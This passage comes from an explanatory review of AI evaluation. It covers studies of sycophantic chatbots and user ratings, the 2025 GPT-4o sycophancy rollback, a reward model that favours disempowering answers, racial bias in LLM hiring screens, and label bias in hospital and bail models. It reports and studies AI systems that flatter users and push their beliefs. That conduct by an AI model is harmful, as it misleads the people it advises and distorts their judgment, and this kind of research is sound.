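Sycophantic advice made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice higher and trusted its source more. The effects were smaller but still substantial when people discussed their own conflicts in live chats. The confidence intervals for those chats imply a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations in how right people felt and about 0.3 in how they rated the advice.

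Most of these measures are self-reported feelings and intentions, but Cheng and colleagues also read letters that participants wrote to the other person. In an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after disapproving advice and 50% after sycophantic advice. Another exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

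In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict is some reason to count the change as a harm, although its members' norms may differ from other people's. The live chats have no such standard because nobody heard the other side. Some of the 800 participants may have been right or had good reasons not to apologize. A chatbot that disapproved of everybody would score well on users' willingness to make amends, so this isn't a general measure of good advice.

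### Changing the rating without changing the effect

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. Participants who thought a person had written the advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who trusted the source less were therefore about as easily influenced by it, so a low trust rating would have been a poor sign that they were safe from bad advice.

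Conversely, people can rate AI advice highly even when it doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants got advice from a language model, from another person or from nobody. On average, they rated the model's advice higher than the human advice for quality (3.72 against 2.63) and found it much more convincing (5.01 against 3.45). They also reported that it changed their minds slightly more. Yet neither kind of advice changed what participants did when their choices carried incentives, and their confidence in their decisions didn't differ significantly between the three groups. A developer who had only the ratings would conclude that the model was the more useful adviser, but the measured choices provide no evidence that either was useful.

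Ratings can also favor different chatbots depending on what the researcher asks about. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, summarizes a study in which Hall and Hart had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the participant's view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more detail.

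Liking, enjoyment, the wish to return and the feeling of having learned are self-reports. Hall and Hart could measure the length and detail of the replies from the text, and they interpreted longer, more detailed replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That may be right, but people also write more when they are defending themselves or answering questions. None of these measures shows that anyone understood their relationship better, or that the relationship improved.

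In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot's effects on liking, enjoyment and the amount of thought in people's replies were close to those of the validating chatbot. If the two are that similar, preference labels based on whether users enjoyed the conversation would favor the way popular chatbots already behave. Preference labels based on what users said they had learned would instead favor a chatbot that argues back.

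### Advice in thirty kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and used 30 tasks from earlier economics research, including dividing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and valuing a carbon offset. They took the tasks from an existing collection so that they couldn't pick ones that favored a particular result. Most of the tasks involved real money.

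Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they read the task, said which way they were leaning, and then either went straight to the decision or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer chatbots. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Participants started the chat with an editable prepared message that described the task and their leaning, so the chatbot always had a view it could support.

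The researchers listed 201 arguments that could come up across the tasks and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. They then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. If sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, this gap should grow.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
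|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot took the participant's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this effect but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chat. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

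Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot despite its slant. The gap shrank more in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The time people spent chatting made no clear difference. People may also have allowed for the flattery. If a user expects a chatbot to give 62% of its arguments to the user's own side, a reply with 40% would be a warning, and a reply with 77% would seem like a real endorsement, even if it came from a chatbot instructed to be encouraging. This would explain why the extra sycophancy had an effect while the ordinary amount did little harm. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leaning more than others did.

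A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. If one person wants to give a stranger nothing and another wants to give everything, moving both towards the middle doesn't make either wiser. Better evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill. On those tasks, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. On the other tasks, they became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but this is also self-reported.

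The narrowing falls from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers use participants' stated certainty, instead of their choices, in the three tasks that offered only two options. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that some of the change in these tasks may be noise, because a person who starts out firmly on one side and becomes a little more erratic can only move towards the other. They found no sign of this in the remaining tasks.

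Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could fairly easily be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but they go in the same direction as the effects on choices. Ratings and effects on choices also agreed across the two language models behind the chatbot. People found GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o, and the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap at least as much.

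### Why the results differ

The experiments on quarrels and on economic decisions seem to give conflicting results on whether sycophantic advice distorts people's judgment and whether people want it. Much of the difference arises because the experiments compared sycophantic advice with different things.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group that received no advice. In the live chats, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 out of 7 after sycophantic advice and about 4.2 after disapproving advice. Without a no-advice group, the experiment can't show whether the whole difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer they were right or because the disapproving one made them doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann make this criticism, and their own design avoids the problem by including decisions without a chat.

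A neutral chatbot wouldn't fully solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as quiet approval. Someone who describes a fight with a friend and hears no objection may reasonably conclude that they did nothing wrong.

The two studies also measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann track the gap between two groups, so they can't detect a change that affects both equally. If a chatbot led everyone to keep ten cents more for themselves in the money-sharing task, the gap would stay the same. Cheng and colleagues measured the average itself, so they would have detected the change. In a quarrel, most people probably lean towards their own side to begin with, and the concern is that a chatbot would push them all further that way.

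A chatbot that reads the rules of an investment task can supply a fact or an argument that the participant missed, but one that reads only one person's account of a quarrel has no independent information about what happened and can mostly add a judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks, which is evidence against a simple rule that advice is dangerous whenever morality is involved. But giving money to an anonymous stranger puts less of a person's self-image at stake than a fight with a partner does, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

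Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer agreement to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who already get a good deal of agreement don't want more. Both would be true if approval rises with agreement up to some point and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other language models. All of them supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it, though 73.5% did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The models' average support for the user's leaning hasn't risen since 2024, so developers may have already reached roughly the amount of agreement that users like. If so, there is less reason to fear that flattery will keep increasing, but the present amount isn't necessarily good for people.

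An experiment could separate these explanations by having people talk to an AI about real quarrels and comparing them with people who had no chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial close to this design, which assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness after each session could easily miss the harm described in the title, because it concerns people's interactions with other people.

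### Approval in real conversations

Experiments with volunteers have to avoid serious harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* restricted its sycophantic chatbots to a few harmless topics, and Cheng and colleagues also designed their studies to limit the risk to participants. Records of ordinary use include people in crisis, people with delusions and people who make major decisions after a chat. But nobody assigned these users to different kinds of advice, so the records are weaker evidence about cause and effect.

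In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into thinking that economic needs matter more than wildlife. It might also write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

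The researchers call this disempowerment. They mostly measured the potential for it, because privacy rules limited them to single conversations and they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user valued or did next. An automated system rated each conversation for signs of risk, such as the AI confirming that the user was being persecuted, declaring a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or writing the full text of every message in a romance for the user. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

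The evidence about approval comes from conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 in which users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where the text contained signs that a problem had actually occurred, approval was below average if users seemed to have acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgments, but still above average if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

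The fall in approval resembles the shopping experiment, where satisfaction with the misleading chatbot dropped after buyers learned what they had bought. Some users sent AI-written messages and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The exception also fits this explanation, because a person who sends an awkward message soon sees how the other person reacts, while a person who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never find proof against it that they would accept.

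Approval might also fall because of how the researchers identified harm. They could recognize actual harm mainly from what users wrote later in the same conversation, including expressions of regret. Users who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down, so the method partly selects dissatisfied people. It misses people who sent the AI's message, were pleased with the result and never mentioned it again, as well as people who regretted sending it but didn't return to the chat. The lower approval therefore can't be read as the average opinion of everyone who followed the advice.

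### Who leaves a rating

Most users of a chatbot never press either button, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with ordinary conversations and 80% are satisfied with intensely personal ones. In ordinary conversations, 2% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating. The share of thumbs-up is then

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 67%

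If satisfied users in personal conversations are more grateful and 4% of them leave a rating, 80% of the ratings in those conversations are thumbs-up. That is 13 points higher than in the other conversations, even though users are equally satisfied in both. These numbers are invented, but the risky conversations were concentrated in personal subjects, so a difference in how often satisfied users leave ratings could contribute to what Sharma and colleagues found. Comparing conversations about the same subject and asking a random sample of users for a rating would both help show whether it does.

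Selection also makes the trend over time hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose during the year, especially after May 2025. The AI may have changed, different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun trusting the AI with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

The automated ratings are also limited, because a system that reads only the user's account can't check whether a partner the AI calls abusive really is abusive. The same words could mislead one user and help another leave a dangerous home. In the second case, the user's high rating would be deserved, but the system would still classify the conversation as risky.

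Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on prepared examples, so the results didn't depend on which users choose to leave ratings. The model's training was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment. This shows how a preference for such answers could pass into training, though not how often users have that preference. The researchers add that some people may want to defer to someone else, and that deference isn't always harmful. People who ask a lawyer what to write in a letter, for example, usually don't feel they have lost their independence.

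### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. Before the release, the company had different kinds of human judgment available, and these conflicted. Lee cites OpenAI's May 2025 account of the failure as evidence that rewarding answers people like makes chatbots agreeable.

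According to that account, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. It also said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem, so the problem can't be attributed to the thumbs-up data alone.

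OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The results suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before its release said that its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. Their impressions were preference labels, like the users' ratings. But the testers were looking for changes in how the model behaved, while a user who presses thumbs-up is usually reacting to one answer to their own question. An answer that praises one business plan can seem kind, and the problem becomes obvious only when the model praises every plan.

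OpenAI released the update after seeing favorable numbers from users, despite the unease of a few expert testers. It later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and would hold back future models over concerns like the testers', even when the A/B results looked good.

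## What audits of historical records find about outcome data

Flattery doesn't affect outcome labels such as hospital bills and court records, so they avoid the problem that OpenAI had with its users' ratings. But outcome labels can still differ systematically from the target, which is called target variable bias. To measure this bias, an auditor needs a second, better measure of the target for the same people. Few datasets contain one, and the best-known one that does comes from an American hospital.

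### Health costs and health needs

Many US hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool. They had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

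The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, as a proxy for medical need. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool looked fair when judged by the proxy, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator with only the billing records would have had little reason to object.

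But the medical records showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

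The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so patients with the same costs could differ in how ill they were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers matched patients on their specific conditions. Everyone in the study was insured, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes other than lack of insurance, such as transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. A tool that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

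To express the disparity as a number of patients, the researchers simulated swaps. They began with the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black. They compared a White patient above this cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

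The 46.5% figure measures how unequal the selection was. A better tool wouldn't necessarily reach it, because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a tool would have to predict. The figure also describes the patients flagged automatically, while doctors had a say in who enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

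The better measure is also flawed. A chronic condition appears in a patient's file only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true disparity was larger than the audit found. Need is also a proxy for benefit, because hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain the most from the program. The audit didn't test this assumption.

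### When extra information makes predictions worse

A developer who doubts a label may give the model more information to compensate. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can backfire when the label is biased, with arrest as a proxy for crime as its main example.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offenses in neighborhood A and a quarter of those in neighborhood B. One person from each neighborhood had two arrests last year. The person from A probably committed about four offenses, and the person from B about eight. Suppose also that people in both places average four offenses a year, and that they tend to move halfway back to the average the following year.

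| | Arrests last year | Likely offenses last year | Expected offenses next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person from A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Person from B | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |

A model given only the arrest records rates these two people the same. A model also given their neighborhoods predicts arrests better by rating the person from A as the greater risk, even though the person from B will probably commit more crimes.

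Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let X be the information the model already uses, Z the extra information, Y* the target and Y the proxy. Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher Y but with a lower or unchanged Y*. A model trained on Y will then predict Y* with a smaller average squared error if it leaves Z out. The same holds with the directions reversed. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in Z. If the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra information helps as usual.

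Developers can check how a feature such as location (Z) relates to recorded arrests (Y), but not how it relates to actual crimes (Y*), because nobody recorded those. The researchers had data on later arrests for 25,918 felony cases from a US county, so they simulated the later crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data couldn't show which assumption was right.

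To test this on the hospital case, the researchers trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the program, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Developers can therefore undo some of the damage from a bad label without replacing it, but they need to understand how the label is wrong to know which inputs to drop.

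### Defendants whom judges detained

The hospital could look up diagnoses for everyone in the study, but a bail court never learns whether the defendants it detains would have returned to court.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, because they were in jail. A model trained on these records could learn that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear in court. The records of defendants who hadn't paid their bail in full have the same defect, since most of these defendants stayed in jail and 99.3% appeared.

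The researchers tried five ways of handling such cases in the training data.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | They would have appeared if released |
| Change the label to "failed to appear" | None of them would have appeared if released |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judges, and every defendant had some chance of release |
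| Copy the labels of the most similar released defendants | Defendants who look similar in the data behave similarly |

The court records can't be used to test any of these assumptions. The researchers trained three types of model with each treatment of detained defendants and tested them on new cases. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 for the released defendants, so all predicted poorly. Yet their predictions differed considerably, and depended more on the treatment than on the type of model. An evaluator who looked only at scores for released defendants would have had almost no basis for choosing between treatments, even though the choice can change whether the same person looks safe or risky.

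Giving more weight to similar defendants produced almost the same results as leaving out the detained ones. The first two treatments in the table are implausible, but Steging and Zbiegień suggest using them as lower and upper bounds. If a conclusion holds under both, it doesn't depend much on the missing outcomes.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more people than others, which supplies part of the missing information. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in 2017 for a method called contraction. It compares a model with judges on two quantities that D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, also discusses. The acceptance rate is the share of defendants released. The failure rate is the share of all defendants, including those detained, who were released and then failed to appear. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

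1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of the 900 failed to appear.
2. Have the model rank those 900 people by predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until 700 remain, to match a strict judge who released 700 of 1,000. Suppose the 200 people removed include 50 of the 90 who failed to appear.
4. Compare the failures. The model's 700 include 40, a failure rate of 4% of the original 1,000. If 56 of the strict judge's 700 failed to appear, that judge's rate is 5.6%, and the model did better.

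The model only shortens a list of people whose behavior the court observed, so nobody has to guess an outcome. But the comparison is fair only if the two judges had similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. Release also has to affect defendants the same way whichever judge orders it, and releasing one person must not change how another behaves. The method can't evaluate a model that would release more than 900 people.

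It also assumes that the model would have detained the same 100 defendants the lenient judge detained. Suppose the model would have released 30 of them. Its 700 releases would then consist of 670 people whom the lenient judge also released, with perhaps 36 failures, and 30 people whose behavior is unknown. The total could be anywhere from 36 to 66 failures, so the model might do better or worse than the strict judge, who had 56. The lenient judge may also have known something about those 30 that isn't in the data, such as how they answered a question in court.

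D'Amour's general rule is that the uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the model would accept but the human decision-maker rejected. Evaluators can therefore judge a model quite precisely if it would release few people whom judges detained. They learn much less about a model that would release many of them, although finding detained people who could be released may be a reason to build a model.

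A randomized experiment can do better than historical records. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which judges receive AI advice in randomly chosen cases and decide the others without it. The evaluator can then calculate exactly how the two groups differ in errors, including needless detentions, even though nobody can observe which detentions were needless.

Random assignment makes this possible because the two groups contain about the same number of people who would appear in court if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. In the group whose judges receive advice, 660 defendants are released and appear, compared with 644 in the other group. The judges with advice must then have detained 16 fewer people who would have appeared. The evaluator doesn't need to know the total number of such people, because it cancels out. For a model that decides alone, the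 method still gives only a range, though using both groups can make the range narrower than using the more lenient group alone.

Needless detentions matter to the choice of outcome label because they harm different people than mistaken releases do. D'Amour illustrates this with loans. A lender loses money on every default, while applicants who would have repaid bear most of the harm when they are rejected. A score based only on observed defaults includes the lender's losses but omits those of the rejected applicants.

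### Past hiring as a standard

An employer's response to a job application is a decision too, so a record of past responses can contain prejudice as well as good judgment. Researchers have measured this prejudice by sending employers fictitious applications under different names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

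In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements to create 24,024 pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

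The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White names by 2.12 points. It treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs and chose the one with the White name in 953. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of those nine results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

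Suppose an evaluator scored the models by how closely their racial gap matched the employers' gap of 2.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo would come first, because its gap is almost the same. GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model that favored Black names by a statistically insignificant 0.14 points, would rank lower because its gap differs from the employers' by more than 2.2 points. The evaluator would therefore rank a model that reproduced the employers' discrimination above one that showed almost none.

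In this test, the evaluator can work out the right answer without outcome data. The two candidates differ only in their names, so a fair screener should show no gap between them. Gao and colleagues say that a preference for Black names is therefore a fault as well. But a model could meet this standard by answering yes to everybody, so the audit can't show whether any of the models picks people who would do the job well.

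The audit also cannot show why the direction changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused it. In this stage, developers use methods such as RLHF to adjust the behavior of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The race and gender results fit this explanation because models that favored Black names also tended to favor women. But the audit included only one model from 2023, and the later models differ from it in training data and size as well as post-training. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024 favored Black names by 3.01 and 0.16 points, so the year of release explains only part of the variation.

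A more direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Varying the prompt and the names would also help, because the audit used one prompt throughout and took its names from published experiments, which may have been in later models' training data.

### Training on a better outcome

Developers can train on a better measure of the target when one is available. Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models from the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The models differed only in the outcome they learned to predict. The table shows the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

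| Outcome used for training | Share of all medical costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the group, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought it minor, because each model did fairly well even on the outcomes it hadn't learned to predict. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a replacement tool could achieve, because the model behind it had to predict illness in advance.

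The tool's manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) revisited the case in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, using a method that needs much less data. They used the records of 1,024 patients to estimate how much data a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each racial group. When they defined high-risk patients by total cost, they estimated that one group would need about 39% more data, a difference of 0.47 on a logarithmic scale. When they used chronic conditions instead, they found no significant difference.

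The method favors the label that makes the two groups look most alike, which isn't always the most accurate one. A label could be equally wrong for both groups, or the groups could differ for real reasons, such as damp housing. A large difference between the groups is a reason to investigate the label, but checking whether it measures need requires medical evidence.

### Asking experts about missing outcomes

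Court records don't show whether detained defendants would have fled if released, so a developer might rely on expert judgment instead. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) propose using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. Suppose every judge detains defendants who have fled twice before. Contraction provides no information about these defendants, because even the most lenient judge releases none of them, but a developer could add them to the training data labeled as likely to flee.

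This approach is more cautious than labeling every detained defendant as a failure, because it uses only decisions on which judges agree. The paper recommends training on these labels when there is reason to believe that the judges' agreement comes from expertise. When it is unclear whether the experts are right, developers can still use the labels to find cases where a model disagrees with them, and investigate those cases without assuming that the model is wrong.

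In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used expert judgment in a study of 2,497 patients who were comatose after being revived from cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of these patients, nobody knows whether they could have recovered. In most of these cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery. In the others, organ failure or another cardiac arrest intervened.

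Three to five experts read a summary of each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the truth, and score models on them separately.

For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, the researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better, and AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient who recovered a higher chance of recovery than one who didn't. For patients without known outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate. The first two models in the table use XGBoost, a common method for tabular data.

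| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained on known outcomes | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, with experts' estimates added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, trained on known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

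The models gave very different probabilities, but their AUROC hardly changed, so an evaluator who relied on it would have thought they were interchangeable. The models trained only on known outcomes gave patients whose outcomes were unknown a much higher chance of recovery than the experts did. The models that came closer to the experts gave worse probabilities for patients whose outcomes were known.

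About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so predicting 68% for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. The strongly aligned network scored 0.407, mainly because its predictions were too low for patients who did recover. But the researchers had also given patients with known poor outcomes 32 times as much weight when training this network, so the experts' estimates don't explain all of its error. In the XGBoost models, which are a cleaner comparison, adding the experts' estimates worsened the score from 0.120 to 0.173.

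These results don't show that the experts were wrong. About 67% of the patients they assessed were in the most severe category of coma, compared with 9% of the patients who recovered. The experts also read a summary of each case, while the models had only nine facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. A model would have to give two patients with the same nine facts the same chance of recovery, even if a doctor saw them as quite different.

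The experts could still share a bias. Doctors who expect a patient not to recover may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the expectation. Experts who learned from such cases may be too pessimistic about similar patients. Doctors' decisions left the outcome records incomplete, and filling the gaps with other doctors' opinions can bring back the same error in the form of rater bias.

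The value of agreement among experts depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose three experts each predict whether patients will recover, and each is wrong for 20% of the patients. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they had the same training, they will always agree and still be wrong 20% of the time.

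Expert agreement is stronger evidence when the experts judge separately and have seen how similar cases turned out. A judge who releases many people with a certain kind of record learns how often they return to court, but if every judge detains such people, none of them learns this. Experts can therefore be most consistent in cases where nobody has tested their judgment, which are also the cases where expert labels would be most useful.

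Researchers could test the experts by including patients whose outcomes are known but hidden from the experts. If the experts gave a group of these patients a 5% chance of recovery and 20% recovered, their estimates for the other patients would probably be too low as well. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals also differ in how long they continue treatment. Hospitals that continue longer are like lenient judges, because their records show what happens to some patients for whom other hospitals would have withdrawn life support. As with judges, the comparison would work only if the hospitals treated similar patients.

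## Forecasts and field experiments as tests of AI output

Court and hospital records have gaps because someone's decision determined which outcomes could be observed. Forecasts of public events mostly avoid this problem. For example, anyone can see the score of a football match, and it doesn't depend on what a chatbot predicted or what people thought of the prediction. Experiments in which a company randomly shows people different versions of a message or web page also avoid the problem. The case for outcome labels is strongest in these two settings, though each has its own faults.

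### How many events a forecaster needs

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the chance really is 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecaster who claims to be certain the event will happen has a worse expected score, 0.20. The Brier score therefore penalizes exaggerated confidence, although human raters often reward it.

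A single event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose each event in a series has an 80% chance of happening, and forecaster A predicts 80% for each while forecaster B predicts 70%. B's expected score is 0.17, slightly worse than A's, but B scores better on any event that doesn't happen. B is ahead about 32% of the time after ten independent events, about 9% of the time after 100, and almost never after 1,000.

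Differences in skill are also small compared with the effect of luck on the score for a single forecast. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites older results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters, in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy) scored 0.096 and the general public scored about 0.121. That gap is about 0.025, while the score for one 80% forecast can differ by 0.60 depending on whether the event happens.

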